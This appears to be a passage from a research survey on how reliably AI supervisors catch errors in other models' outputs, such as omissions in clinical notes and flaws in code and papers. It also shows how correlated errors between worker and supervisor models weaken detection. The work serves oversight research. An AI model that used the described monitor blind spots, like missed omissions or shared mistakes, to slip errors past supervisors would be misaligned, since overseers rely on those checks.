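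GPT-4.1 identified the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged 87.5% of those claims, so it caught about 78% of errors that were not reflected in the checklist score. It flagged every invented study, and 94% of the wrong doses that it had identified as claims. But it also flagged the corresponding original text in 55.3% of the pairs, so flags were only about 1.4 times as common on the faulty text as on the original. Nobody checked how many of the flags on the original text were justified.

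Searching specialist medical sources instead of the open web might reduce the false alarms. Farrow and colleagues considered a more thorough system that does this, but it produced about 170 claims per answer, and their budget didn't cover checking them all. For now, retrieval is better suited to flagging particular claims for a person to check than to rejecting whole answers.

### Generating checks and choosing among them

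Another approach is to have a model write as many task-specific checks as possible. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tried this on due diligence, in which lawyers examine a company's documents before a deal. GPT-5.6 Sol read the task and its documents in several ways. It proposed checks freely, went through contracts clause by clause, followed names across documents, and compared stated facts with the supporting schedules. It also revised earlier checks to restore missing figures and references.

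On four tasks not used to develop it, the method produced between 336 and 478 candidate checks per task. Experts had written 58 to 73 criteria for each task, and the candidates covered 87.6% of them. Someone who knew the experts' list could have picked 60 candidates that covered just as much, but the 60 that the system ranked highest without seeing the list covered only 34.9%.

The system ranked a check higher if many other candidates resembled it, which favours requirements that the model has already expressed several times. Removing the lowest-ranked 30% of candidates raised F1 by 0.066. Two methods that used a model to prune the candidates each lowered F1 by 0.098, because they discarded useful checks.

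Keeping every candidate check does not work if an output has to pass them all. With 400 independent checks, even if each wrongly failed only 1% of correct reports, nearly every correct report would fail at least one.

Additional checks of the same kind raised coverage by at most 1.5 percentage points, while each new way of searching the documents raised it by 6 to 10 points. Following names across documents, for example, can expose a contradiction that does not appear in any single document. The size of the selection gap is less certain than its existence, because there were only four test tasks and the same model generated the checks and decided which ones matched the experts'. A ranking method that avoids repetition might also do much better than the one Karkehabadi and colleagues used.

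### What a clinical note leaves out

The errors that supervisors miss include omissions, such as skipped steps in agent runs. Omissions matter especially for AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in scribes' notes.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how well supervisors detect errors in clinical notes. They needed correct notes for comparison, but all 98 clinician-written notes they audited differed from the transcript in at least one important way. So they had a model list the facts that each transcript established, and used the list to repair the note. They then made 293 copies with a fact removed and 202 with content added or altered, and compared each with the repaired note.

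Removing a fact completely from a note was difficult. Nearly a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of attempts at complete removal failed a later check, usually because the fact was still there somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

The supervisor received the transcript and the note. Fox and colleagues varied its instructions in three ways, which made eight designs. In every design it checked whether the transcript supported the note, and in half of them it also checked whether the note left out anything important. It gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times, with the answers combined.

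| What the supervisor checked | Answer | Times asked | Discrimination, added or altered content | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
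| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where 0.5 is chance. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, it scored at least 0.95 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of the Gemini designs flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions while raising few false alarms, so how much a supervisor catches on single notes depends partly on the model.

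People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and did about equally well on omissions and factual mistakes. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only rough.

### Why rewording and voting did not help

Supervisors probably miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to examine. A supervisor can compare a wrong dose in a note with the transcript, but nothing in the note prompts it to check for an allergy that was never mentioned there. AbsenceBench, a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues, gives a similar explanation for language models in general. Their attention mechanism relates pieces of text to one another, and a gap provides nothing to attend to. Inserting a marker wherever text was missing restored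 much of the lost accuracy, but a supervisor checking a clinical note can't mark an omission it hasn't found.

If this is right, changing how the question is asked should affect how often the supervisor flags notes without making it much better at choosing which ones. This is roughly what happened. In the single yes/no design, asking whether a note was complete as well as supported raised the flag rate from 9.6% to 40.3% on notes with omissions, but also from 8.9% to 31.8% on clean notes. Asking eight times instead of once improved discrimination by at most about 0.05. Combining answers reduces random variation, but it doesn't help if the supervisor never made the necessary comparison in any of them.

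Fox and colleagues also had a program repeatedly rewrite the prompt and keep the versions that scored best. One rewritten prompt improved paired discrimination by 5.2 points on the notes used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original on new notes. The supervisors in these tests ran without extended reasoning, which affected how well another rewritten prompt worked.

### Turning an absence into a series of checks

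The fix that worked was to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. This replaces the question "is anything missing?" with specific questions such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method.

In the first, separate calls to the model carry out the steps:

1. One call extracts the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
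2. Another removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest.
3. Further calls check whether each fact is in the note.
4. A fixed rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The second version lists and checks within one prompt, which the automatic rewriting had produced. Without an allowance for reasoning, this prompt was almost useless, flagging 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of clean ones. When the model had room to carry out the prompt's instructions, it gave most clean notes a perfect 10, so Fox and colleagues could flag any note that scored lower in at least two of three runs.

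| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The single prompt cost about a tenth as much per note. If 20% of notes have an omission, a flag from the separate steps would be right 69% of the time, and a flag from the single prompt 60% of the time. The absence of a flag would be much less informative, since 16% of the notes left unflagged by the separate steps and 14% of those left unflagged by the single prompt would still have an omission, compared with 20% of all notes.

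The list alone accounts for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, a supervisor that gave one overall score had a discrimination of 0.57 on omissions. This rose to 0.63 when the supervisor was also given the list of facts, and to 0.79 when it had to give a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list. More reasoning also helped, but a supervisor with the list and extra reasoning reached only 0.70 when it gave an overall score.

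Detection also depends on how the verdicts are combined. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes a note's share. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, flagging notes whose share fell below a cutoff caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions. With the same verdicts, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%. A cruder method, which listed about 62 facts and required the note to contain them all, flagged 98.7% of clean notes.

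Looking for missing facts can make a supervisor worse at noticing invented ones. When Fox and colleagues scored notes by the facts they contained, the version with separate steps had a discrimination of only 0.66 on added or altered content, because an invented examination does not remove anything from the note. That version therefore needs a second supervisor to check whether the transcript supports the note. The single prompt did not have this problem and scored 0.98.

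### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Neither version could detect the omission when a note's main statement of a fact was missing but a restatement remained. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination section but still appear in the doctor's reasoning about the diagnosis. Of 57 such notes, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged 4 (7%), about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean notes.

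It is debatable whether these notes are faulty, since someone who reads the whole note can still find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 cases that Fox and colleagues built, the surviving statement was under a different heading, so a reader who looked only in the expected section would miss it. They suggest checking each section separately, but have not tested this.

The rates also changed on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both versions on 261 notes from three commercial scribes, 87 of which had a verified omission. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of those 87 and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes omit more facts than the repaired ones, and some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the earlier audit missed. With a stricter cutoff chosen on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2%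 of the others. Anyone using this method would need to set the cutoff on a sample of their own notes.

The flags from the separate steps were often specific enough to act on. In 34 of the 45 flagged notes with a verified omission, a flag identified the same missing fact as the audit, although a word-matching program made that comparison. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and no outside clinician has labelled the omissions in their test set. They published the prompts and the test set, so others can repeat the main experiments.

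### Asking whether anything else is wrong

A checklist can also end with an open question, such as "is anything else wrong?". This helps catch further errors mainly when they are visible in the output and contradict something the supervisor knows or can look up. HealthBench includes general criteria that appear in many questions, and Farrow and colleagues compared them with the specific criteria relevant to each planted error. For wrong treatments, the general criteria discriminated about as well as the specific ones (0.67 and 0.68). For wrong doses, wrong thresholds and omissions, the general criteria performed at chance, while the relevant specific ones scored between 0.59 and 0.64.

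The open-ended check in Asgari and colleagues' security experiment caught unanticipated omissions, but the supervisor had much less to compare in those small synthetic systems than it would in a medical consultation.

Open questions about completeness can add many false alarms. Fox and colleagues tried one on 300 medical texts, some correct and some containing wrong statements, but none with planted omissions. Asking whether a text was complete as well as correct raised the detection rate from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%. The supervisor's AUROC was about 0.8 either way, so it flagged more texts but was no better at distinguishing faulty texts from correct ones.

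If 200 of 1,000 clinical notes had an omission, adding the completeness question to the single yes/no design would catch about 61 more of those 200 and wrongly flag about 183 more clean notes.

Fox and colleagues' company uses a supervisor whose instructions state that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement did not help, but when it was replaced with an explicit instruction to report omissions, the supervisor caught 25.6% of them, compared with 13.1% after the deletion. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% in both cases. Among the same 1,000 notes, the new instruction would produce about 51 correct flags and 97 false ones.

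## Accuracy in fields with and without clear criteria

Supervisors' measured accuracy tends to fall as the criteria for an error become less clear, and these criteria are clearer in code and mathematics than in research or essay writing. The trend has large exceptions, including poor results on some tasks with perfectly clear criteria. In contested fields, part of the apparent error comes from disagreement among the people who supplied the labels.

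### A test limited to undisputed errors

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a test that includes only errors people can identify objectively. It excludes ordinary summarization, for example, because readers disagree about which details a summary needs. It covers four types of error: faulty reasoning, breaking a stated requirement, departing from a supplied text, and getting a fact wrong.

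GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B produced 900 outputs on three tasks: writing a maths problem that met several requirements, checking a claim against a passage, and answering a question that might contain a false premise. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the outputs, and a second person verified each label.

Twelve models then tried to find the errors. On GPT-4's outputs, human experts had an F1 of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the task. No model exceeded 0.71, while flagging every output would have scored about 0.77. In outputs from the task of checking claims against passages, the newer of two GPT-4 versions missed most of the errors and scored 0.21.

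Clear criteria were not enough for models from early 2024, but newer models do much better on similar material. In Asgari and colleagues' test on RAGTruth, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 88% of the unfaithful texts and wrongly flagged 19% of the faithful ones, even without a checklist. One of Kamoi and colleagues' categories used the same criterion, whether a text agrees with its source, so better models probably account for much of the gain. But the RAGTruth texts were different and may have been easier.

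### The same models in several fields

Comparing fields is easier when the same models take a similar test in each. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, released between late 2024 and spring 2025, on worked solutions in programming, medicine, mathematics, science and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. It also included a small set of law questions. The models had to decide whether a solution was correct and, if not, identify the error. Another model then judged whether this was the error a human expert had identified.

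F1 here treats correct solutions as the positive class. It combines the share of correct solutions that a supervisor passes with the share of passed solutions that are correct. The table also shows the F1 of a supervisor that passes everything, which depends only on the share of correct solutions in each set.

| Field | Best model, F1 | Human experts, F1 | Passing everything, F1 | Errors named, best model | Errors named, human experts |
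|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 | — | — |
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 87% | 87% |
| US law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 82% | 59% |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | — | 0.67 | 87% | — |
| Science | 0.80 | — | 0.67 | 69% | — |

Mathematics and science have the two lowest scores, even though whether a calculation is right does not depend on taste. This suggests that clear criteria are not the main influence on accuracy. The science questions require graduate-level knowledge, and experts wrote the flawed solutions, which may have made the errors harder to notice than a model's own mistakes.

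Recchia and colleagues also gave o3, one of the strongest models in the test, both the correct and the flawed version of each solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the expert's for 79% of the science solutions and 91% of the mathematical ones. Access to the correct solution helped in science, which suggests the task itself was difficult. But even with both versions, o3 and the experts often disagreed about which error came first, so some of the remaining failures may come from how the errors were labelled.

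The mathematical solutions answer questions that involve applying a theorem and are not full written proofs. Accuracy on proofs could be considerably lower than these figures, since small error rates add up over many steps.

In medicine, the human score came from one clinician working alone, while several clinicians had contributed to the labels. A group might have agreed with the labels more often. The clinician's low score also suggests that one person's verdicts may be unreliable as ground truth, even in a field where most questions have a correct answer.

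The hardest task was to find faulty reasoning behind a correct conclusion. Recchia and colleagues collected arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but misdescribed what was wrong with it. The best model found the error in 40% of these arguments, and human experts found it in 26%.

### Differences within software

Programming had the highest score in that comparison, but accuracy varies greatly within the field. Python exercises are short and come with a task statement. Claude Haiku 5.5 was similarly accurate on Mahmud's circuit modules, which also had written specifications.

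The review agents that Yang and colleagues tested missed a larger share of the bugs in real software, especially industrial code, than in the exercises. People had already found the bugs in the real software, so those bugs were no more open to dispute than the ones in the exercises. But the software was larger, and many of its bugs were not visible in the changed lines.

Software also has contested criteria. Two competent developers may disagree about whether a commit message, the short description usually attached to a code change, is good. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines how models rate commit messages and code summaries, and the human raters disagreed enough to distort the results. The clarity of the criterion is therefore a better guide to accuracy than the field.

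### Which types of criterion supervisors judge worst

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested supervisors on 3,486 yes/no checks of whether an answer followed an instruction. It sorted the checks into 13 types and reported the accuracy of four supervisors on each type: Qwen3 235B, gpt-oss 120B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The averages below are unweighted.

| Type of criterion | Average accuracy | Range across supervisors |
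|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 75% | 66–87% |
| Staying in a role or persona | 76% | 71–82% |
| Quality requirements | 76% | 73–83% |
| Staying on topic | 77% | 73–84% |
| Format and structure | 78% | 67–86% |
| Conditional instructions | 79% | 72–85% |
| Content to include | 79% | 72–87% |
| Language | 80% | 70–89% |
| Quantity limits | 81% | 69–89% |
| Content to exclude | 81% | 71–88% |
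| Style and tone | 81% | 79–87% |
| Order | 81% | 61–95% |
| Coherence across a conversation | 82% | 74–91% |

Pan and colleagues single out the five types with the lowest averages. Three of them (task completion, quality and topic) lack a clear boundary between success and failure. Persona checks also have many borderline cases, since it is unclear how far an answer can depart from the role before it fails. Format rules, by contrast, are often exact, but language models are not especially good at verifying layout, and Pan and colleagues suggest using a fixed program for such checks.

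These results only modestly support the idea that accuracy falls as criteria become less clear. Supervisors did well on style and tone, which seem like matters of taste, and worse on conditional instructions, which have a definite logic. The averages for the best and worst types differ by 8 points, while the strongest supervisor, gpt-oss 120B, beat the weakest, GPT-4o, by 15 points overall.

The method also affected how much supervisors disagreed. Three of them judged the same answers by another model. When they judged all the requirements at once without giving reasons, their scores ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they judged one requirement at a time and gave reasons first, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

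All these accuracies are lower than they would be on an ordinary sample of checks. Pan and colleagues first had four models judge every check and discarded those on which all four agreed. They then had the models judge the disputed checks one at a time. If the models now agreed, the check went into an "easy" set. Otherwise, two stronger models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, labelled the check, and it went into a "hard" set only if they agreed. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 56%. The highest was 85%, by o3, which had helped to label the set.

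### Research papers

A reviewer of a research paper has to check its facts and methods, and also judge whether the work is new and important. Most experiments measure only one part of this job.

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four current models to review 200 articles from 20 journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. When each article contained one planted methodological or statistical flaw, detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. For the unaltered articles, 75.6% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection, with a range of 17.5% to 100% across models. An article in a leading journal can still have serious weaknesses, so these percentages are not false-alarm rates.

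Hamroun's models may have missed some flaws because they were told to write general reviews. *FLAWS* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Liu and Shah in which models were poor at finding flaws when they reviewed a paper as a whole, but better when told specifically to look for errors.

Several systems together can find most planted errors. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, they missed only seven of 100. Models have been much worse at anticipating human reviewers' objections. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026) compared reviews by up to eight models from different families with the recorded human reviews of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Even combined, the reviews from all eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers named.

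Part of the reason is that models and people criticise different things. *Beyond Imitation* reports that human reviewers tended to emphasise clarity and novelty, while its AI review system put more weight on validity. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) found that the latest GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from appendices, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers. Many of these criticisms concerned fine technical details not central to the paper. They could still be correct, but a test that counts only weaknesses named by humans would not count them.

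Mueller and colleagues' main measure of omissions counts a weakness as missed if a person raised it and the models didn't. *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (Newsroom America, 2026) points out the limitation of this measure. Some human objections may have been wrong, and some of the models' additional objections may have been right.

The models did better at scoring papers. Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. But the eight models together were only as good as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because they tended to misjudge the same papers.

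In a related experiment, nine models acted as the final decision-maker. Newsroom America reports that they disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, since the conference had used them to reach its decision.

### Correctness and originality

Evidence from several fields suggests that models are better at judging whether research is correct than whether it is original or important. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) had GPT-4o assess papers from two major finance and economics meetings in 2024. A one-standard-deviation increase in the model's score raised a paper's chance of appearing in one of the top three finance journals within two years by 44%. The model's judgements of correctness and exposition accounted for this, while its judgements of originality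 and significance added nothing to the prediction. Telling it to give more weight to importance did not help. GPT-4o is an old model, and publication is only a rough sign of quality.

*ReviewerToo* (2025) likewise found that AI reviewers were good at checking facts and covering the literature, but struggled to assess the novelty of methods and the value of theoretical contributions. The AAAI-26 conference added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and conference staff preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The biologist Heng Li notes that respondents ranked weak big-picture judgement among the AI reviews' top three weaknesses (Li 2026, *Is AI review better than human review?*).

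In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion. They found AI reviews better, by every measure they could construct, than unusually good reviews by well-paid human experts. Li objects that one measure relied on ChatGPT to compare the reviews, and models may favour other models' reasoning. Former editors also chose between reviews, but Li doubts that they had read the papers closely enough to judge scientific depth.

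Other comparisons had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles at BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written each review, and rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. These studies measure which reviews people or models prefer, not how many errors the reviewers found, and those preferences depend partly on what the people or models want from a review.

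False alarms are particularly hard to measure in research papers, because deciding that a criticism is unjustified requires much more knowledge of the paper than checking whether a review mentions a known error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a panel of models to decide whether each AI review had detected each planted error. On one astrophysics paper, a human annotator agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 of these decisions. The panel was less reliable at deciding whether other criticisms were unjustified.

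### Essay scores and unstated standards

Essay scoring has a longer tradition of measuring how much people disagree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used essays by English learners from the ELLIPSE dataset, in which human raters rated each essay from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label, which is the raters' average rounded to a whole number. The human figure compares each rater with the other raters.

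| Judge | Same level as the label |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 51.0% |
| Human rater | 51.4% |

Two of the language models did worse than chance, since choosing among the five levels at random would match the label 20% of the time. The models were consistently too strict. Levels 4 and 5 made up 36.3% of the labels, but none of the three language models gave those levels more than 4.2% of the time.

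A possible explanation is that the human raters shared conventions about how good an essay has to be for each level. Rao and Callison-Burch gave the models a reworded version of the scoring guide, with no sample essays. The researchers inferred the missing conventions from the models' errors but have not tested this explanation. One test would be to give the models a sample essay for each level.

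Decider matched the human figure using the same criteria, scoring 51.0% with the better of its two answer formats. It is a decision model, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing an explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch cannot explain why it did so well, but its result shows that the other models' low scores are not an upper limit for the task.

The labels are also imprecise. Nearly half of them were averages halfway between two levels, which Rao and Callison-Burch rounded up. In its other format, Decider scored the essays an average of 0.46 levels below the labels. This difference would have disappeared if Rao and Callison-Burch had rounded down.

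High agreement can be just as misleading. On answers to questions from a Reddit forum, the three language models matched the human label 65% to 72% of the time, compared with 55% for human raters. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched it 68% of the time. On ratings of assistants' replies, always choosing the same level was right 60% of the time, more often than any of the three models. A supervisor's agreement rate therefore needs to be compared with that of a rule that doesn't use the output's text.

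### Agreement depends on whom researchers ask

A model can agree with one group of people and disagree with another when the groups apply different standards. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared a model's scores on 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers.

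The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, which suggests that they were not careless. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's did. The experts and crowdworkers seem to have valued different things. Making the model 64 times as large did not close the gap, so the model's lack of capability is an unlikely cause.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found a similar pattern with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Both models agreed with the experts much more than the crowdworkers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, the models and the crowdworkers all had negative agreement with the experts. The models gave much lower fluency scores than the experts did, so raters can differ in strictness even on a criterion that sounds simple.

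Researchers often report that a model agrees with people as much as people agree with one another. *PaperCritic* (2026) tested this on 226 criticisms from paper reviews, which three experts rated for soundness, severity and relevance to the paper's claims. Agreement was 0.624 between the experts and the model and 0.597 among the experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts rated 72 research ideas. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59.

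Such comparisons can favour the model if researchers compare it with the average of several people but compare the people with one another individually. Suppose the ratings of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*, and a supervisor is exactly as good as one more person. Its correlation with any one rater is then *ρ*, but its correlation with the average of *k* raters is

*ρ* / √((1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k*).

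With *ρ* = 0.57 and three raters, this is 0.67. The supervisor appears better than the people only because averaging has removed some of their individual quirks. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* identifies this problem in ratings of code summaries and commit messages, and its solution is to compare models with a matched human baseline.

A supervisor can also agree with human raters more closely than they agree with each other. Under the same assumptions, one that always gave the raters' true consensus would correlate at √0.57, or about 0.75, with any one of them, so a model that reaches 0.59 still has room to improve.

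None of these figures can show that the consensus is correct. People can share a mistake, and a supervisor that notices the mistake will lose points for disagreeing. For factual questions, researchers can settle such cases with a source or an experiment. When the criterion is a matter of taste, they can only measure agreement with a particular group.

### Why scores from different tests cannot be ranked

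The table below lists some of these results with earlier ones on code and sources. All the supervisors are from 2026 except those in the conference study, for which the table gives the year of publication.

| Material | What counts as an error | Ground truth | Supervisor | Faulty outputs or errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit code | Module does not meet its specification | Simulation | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% |
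| Open-source software | Known bug | People who found the bug | Agent running Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% | — |
| Texts based on a source | Unfaithful statement | Human annotators | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.1% | 19.4% |
| Journal articles | Planted flaw | Experimenter | Four models, separately | 17.0–60.5% | — |
| Conference papers (2026) | Weakness named by a reviewer | Human reviewers | Eight models, combined | 53–67% | — |

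The rows differ in much more than the clarity of the criteria, so clarity alone may not explain why the percentages appear to fall from top to bottom. The Opus agent could make only five comments to find a bug, the conference study combined eight models, and the journal study used one model at a time. Three rows have no false-alarm rate, so a supervisor could raise its score in those rows by flagging more. Essay scores do not fit in the table because the models chose a level instead of raising flags.

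Even scores on the same measure aren't always comparable. In *FindTheFlaws*, the best models had almost the same F1 on surgery and on medical exam questions. But a model that passed everything would have scored 0.81 on surgery and only 0.44 on the exam questions, so the exam result is much more impressive. Scores also depend on how the cases were selected. Pan and colleagues discarded the checks on which their models agreed at once, so a supervisor that scores 80% on their test could be more accurate in ordinary use than one that scores 90% on a random sample.

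### Separating four causes of a low score

A low score can result from unclear criteria, a difficult task, missing evidence or unreliable labels. To find out which, researchers have to change one of these and keep the others the same. Few studies do this, but some allow a partial answer.

The effect of missing evidence is the easiest to test. When Ghafouri showed supervisors of clinical agents the server's responses from the same runs, false alarms fell sharply. But evidence helps only if the supervisor uses it. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers described figures they had not received. When they received the figures, they gave slightly higher scores and detected fewer errors.

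The experts and models in *InsightPro* agreed least about whether a research idea was sound, even though soundness seems a clearer criterion than importance. Nobody had carried out the proposed research, so the raters had to predict whether it would work.

A stronger supervisor or an answer key should help when a task is difficult. The answer key helped in science, and in *InsightPro*, agreement with experts rose from 0.43 for the small Qwen3.8 27B to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. When a much larger model does no better, as with Narayanan's crowdworkers, the supervisor is more likely to be applying a different standard.

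Researchers can test whether a criterion is unclear by writing it down and seeing whether verdicts change. In Asgari and colleagues' security experiment, supervisors passed most reports that omitted a finding until a checklist required that finding. A criterion can therefore be unclear even when nobody disputes the facts.

Unreliable labels lower the score of even a perfect supervisor. Suppose a supervisor judges a share *a* of yes/no cases correctly, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the measured accuracy is

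*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

Two people checked 160 of Pan and colleagues' labels and agreed with 85% of them. If the labels they disagreed with were wrong, the label error rate *e* is 15%. A supervisor with a true accuracy of 95% would then appear to be 81.5% accurate, and one with a true accuracy of 75% would appear to be 67.5% accurate. Wrong labels therefore also make supervisors look more alike than they are.

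On the same assumptions, a perfect supervisor would score 85%, yet gpt-oss 120B scored 86.2%. The sample of 160 is small enough that chance could explain this. gpt-oss may also have made some of the same mistakes as the models that produced the labels, which the test would have counted as correct.

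## Choosing a supervisor: capability and shared mistakes

A supervisor that is accurate on average can still miss most of a particular worker's errors if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Choosing a supervisor therefore requires checking how often it is right on the cases the worker gets wrong, as well as its general accuracy.

### How often two models are wrong together

Suppose two models judge the same set of false claims, and a model errs when it accepts one as true. The share of the claims that both accept is

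*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates of the two models, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the models tend to err on the same claims. The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is due to the correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues use error rates of 10% and 5% as an example. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.5% of the claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.218, or about 2%, for a total of about 2.5%. The models cannot both be wrong on more than 5% of the claims, because the better model is wrong on only 5%.

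| Correlation | False claims that both models accept | Better model's errors that the other model catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

If the model with the 10% error rate is the worker and the other model is its supervisor, the supervisor would detect 95% of the worker's errors when the two models' errors are independent, about 75% when their correlation is 0.3, and 50% when the correlation is as high as possible.

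That calculation is only approximate, because the formula describes two models judging the same claims, while a supervisor reads text that the worker wrote. The worker produced the false claims in that text, often with an argument for them. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors correlate more strongly here, but they have not tested it. Open-ended answers may help the supervisor, because two wrong numbers can differ, while two wrong yes/no verdicts are always identical. A supervisor that calculates a different wrong number will still flag the worker's answer.

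When two answers have the same origin, their agreement can be almost no evidence that they are correct. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) examined 48 reports in which a model had calculated the error of electricity demand forecasts for Singapore. They compared the figure in each report with the latest result of the model's calculation. The two figures agreed in 43 reports, and in 35 of those both were wrong. A match showed that the model had copied its result correctly, but the calculation could still have used the wrong statistic.

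### Pairing models from different families

A common way to avoid shared mistakes is to choose a supervisor from a different model family, usually from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. For this comparison they used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. The table shows the results for two kinds of probe.

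| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims both accept, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accept, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

When the two models came from different families, their errors were less correlated, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell by only about one percentage point. The drop was small because correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest was the overlap expected from the models' error rates alone. The share varied much more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%.

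Two of the families had only one model each, both relatively inaccurate, which made the pairs from different families look worse. Without those two models, the logistic probes gave 8.4% for both same-family and different-family pairs. The experiment did not include the worker's own text, so family may still matter when a supervisor reads it.

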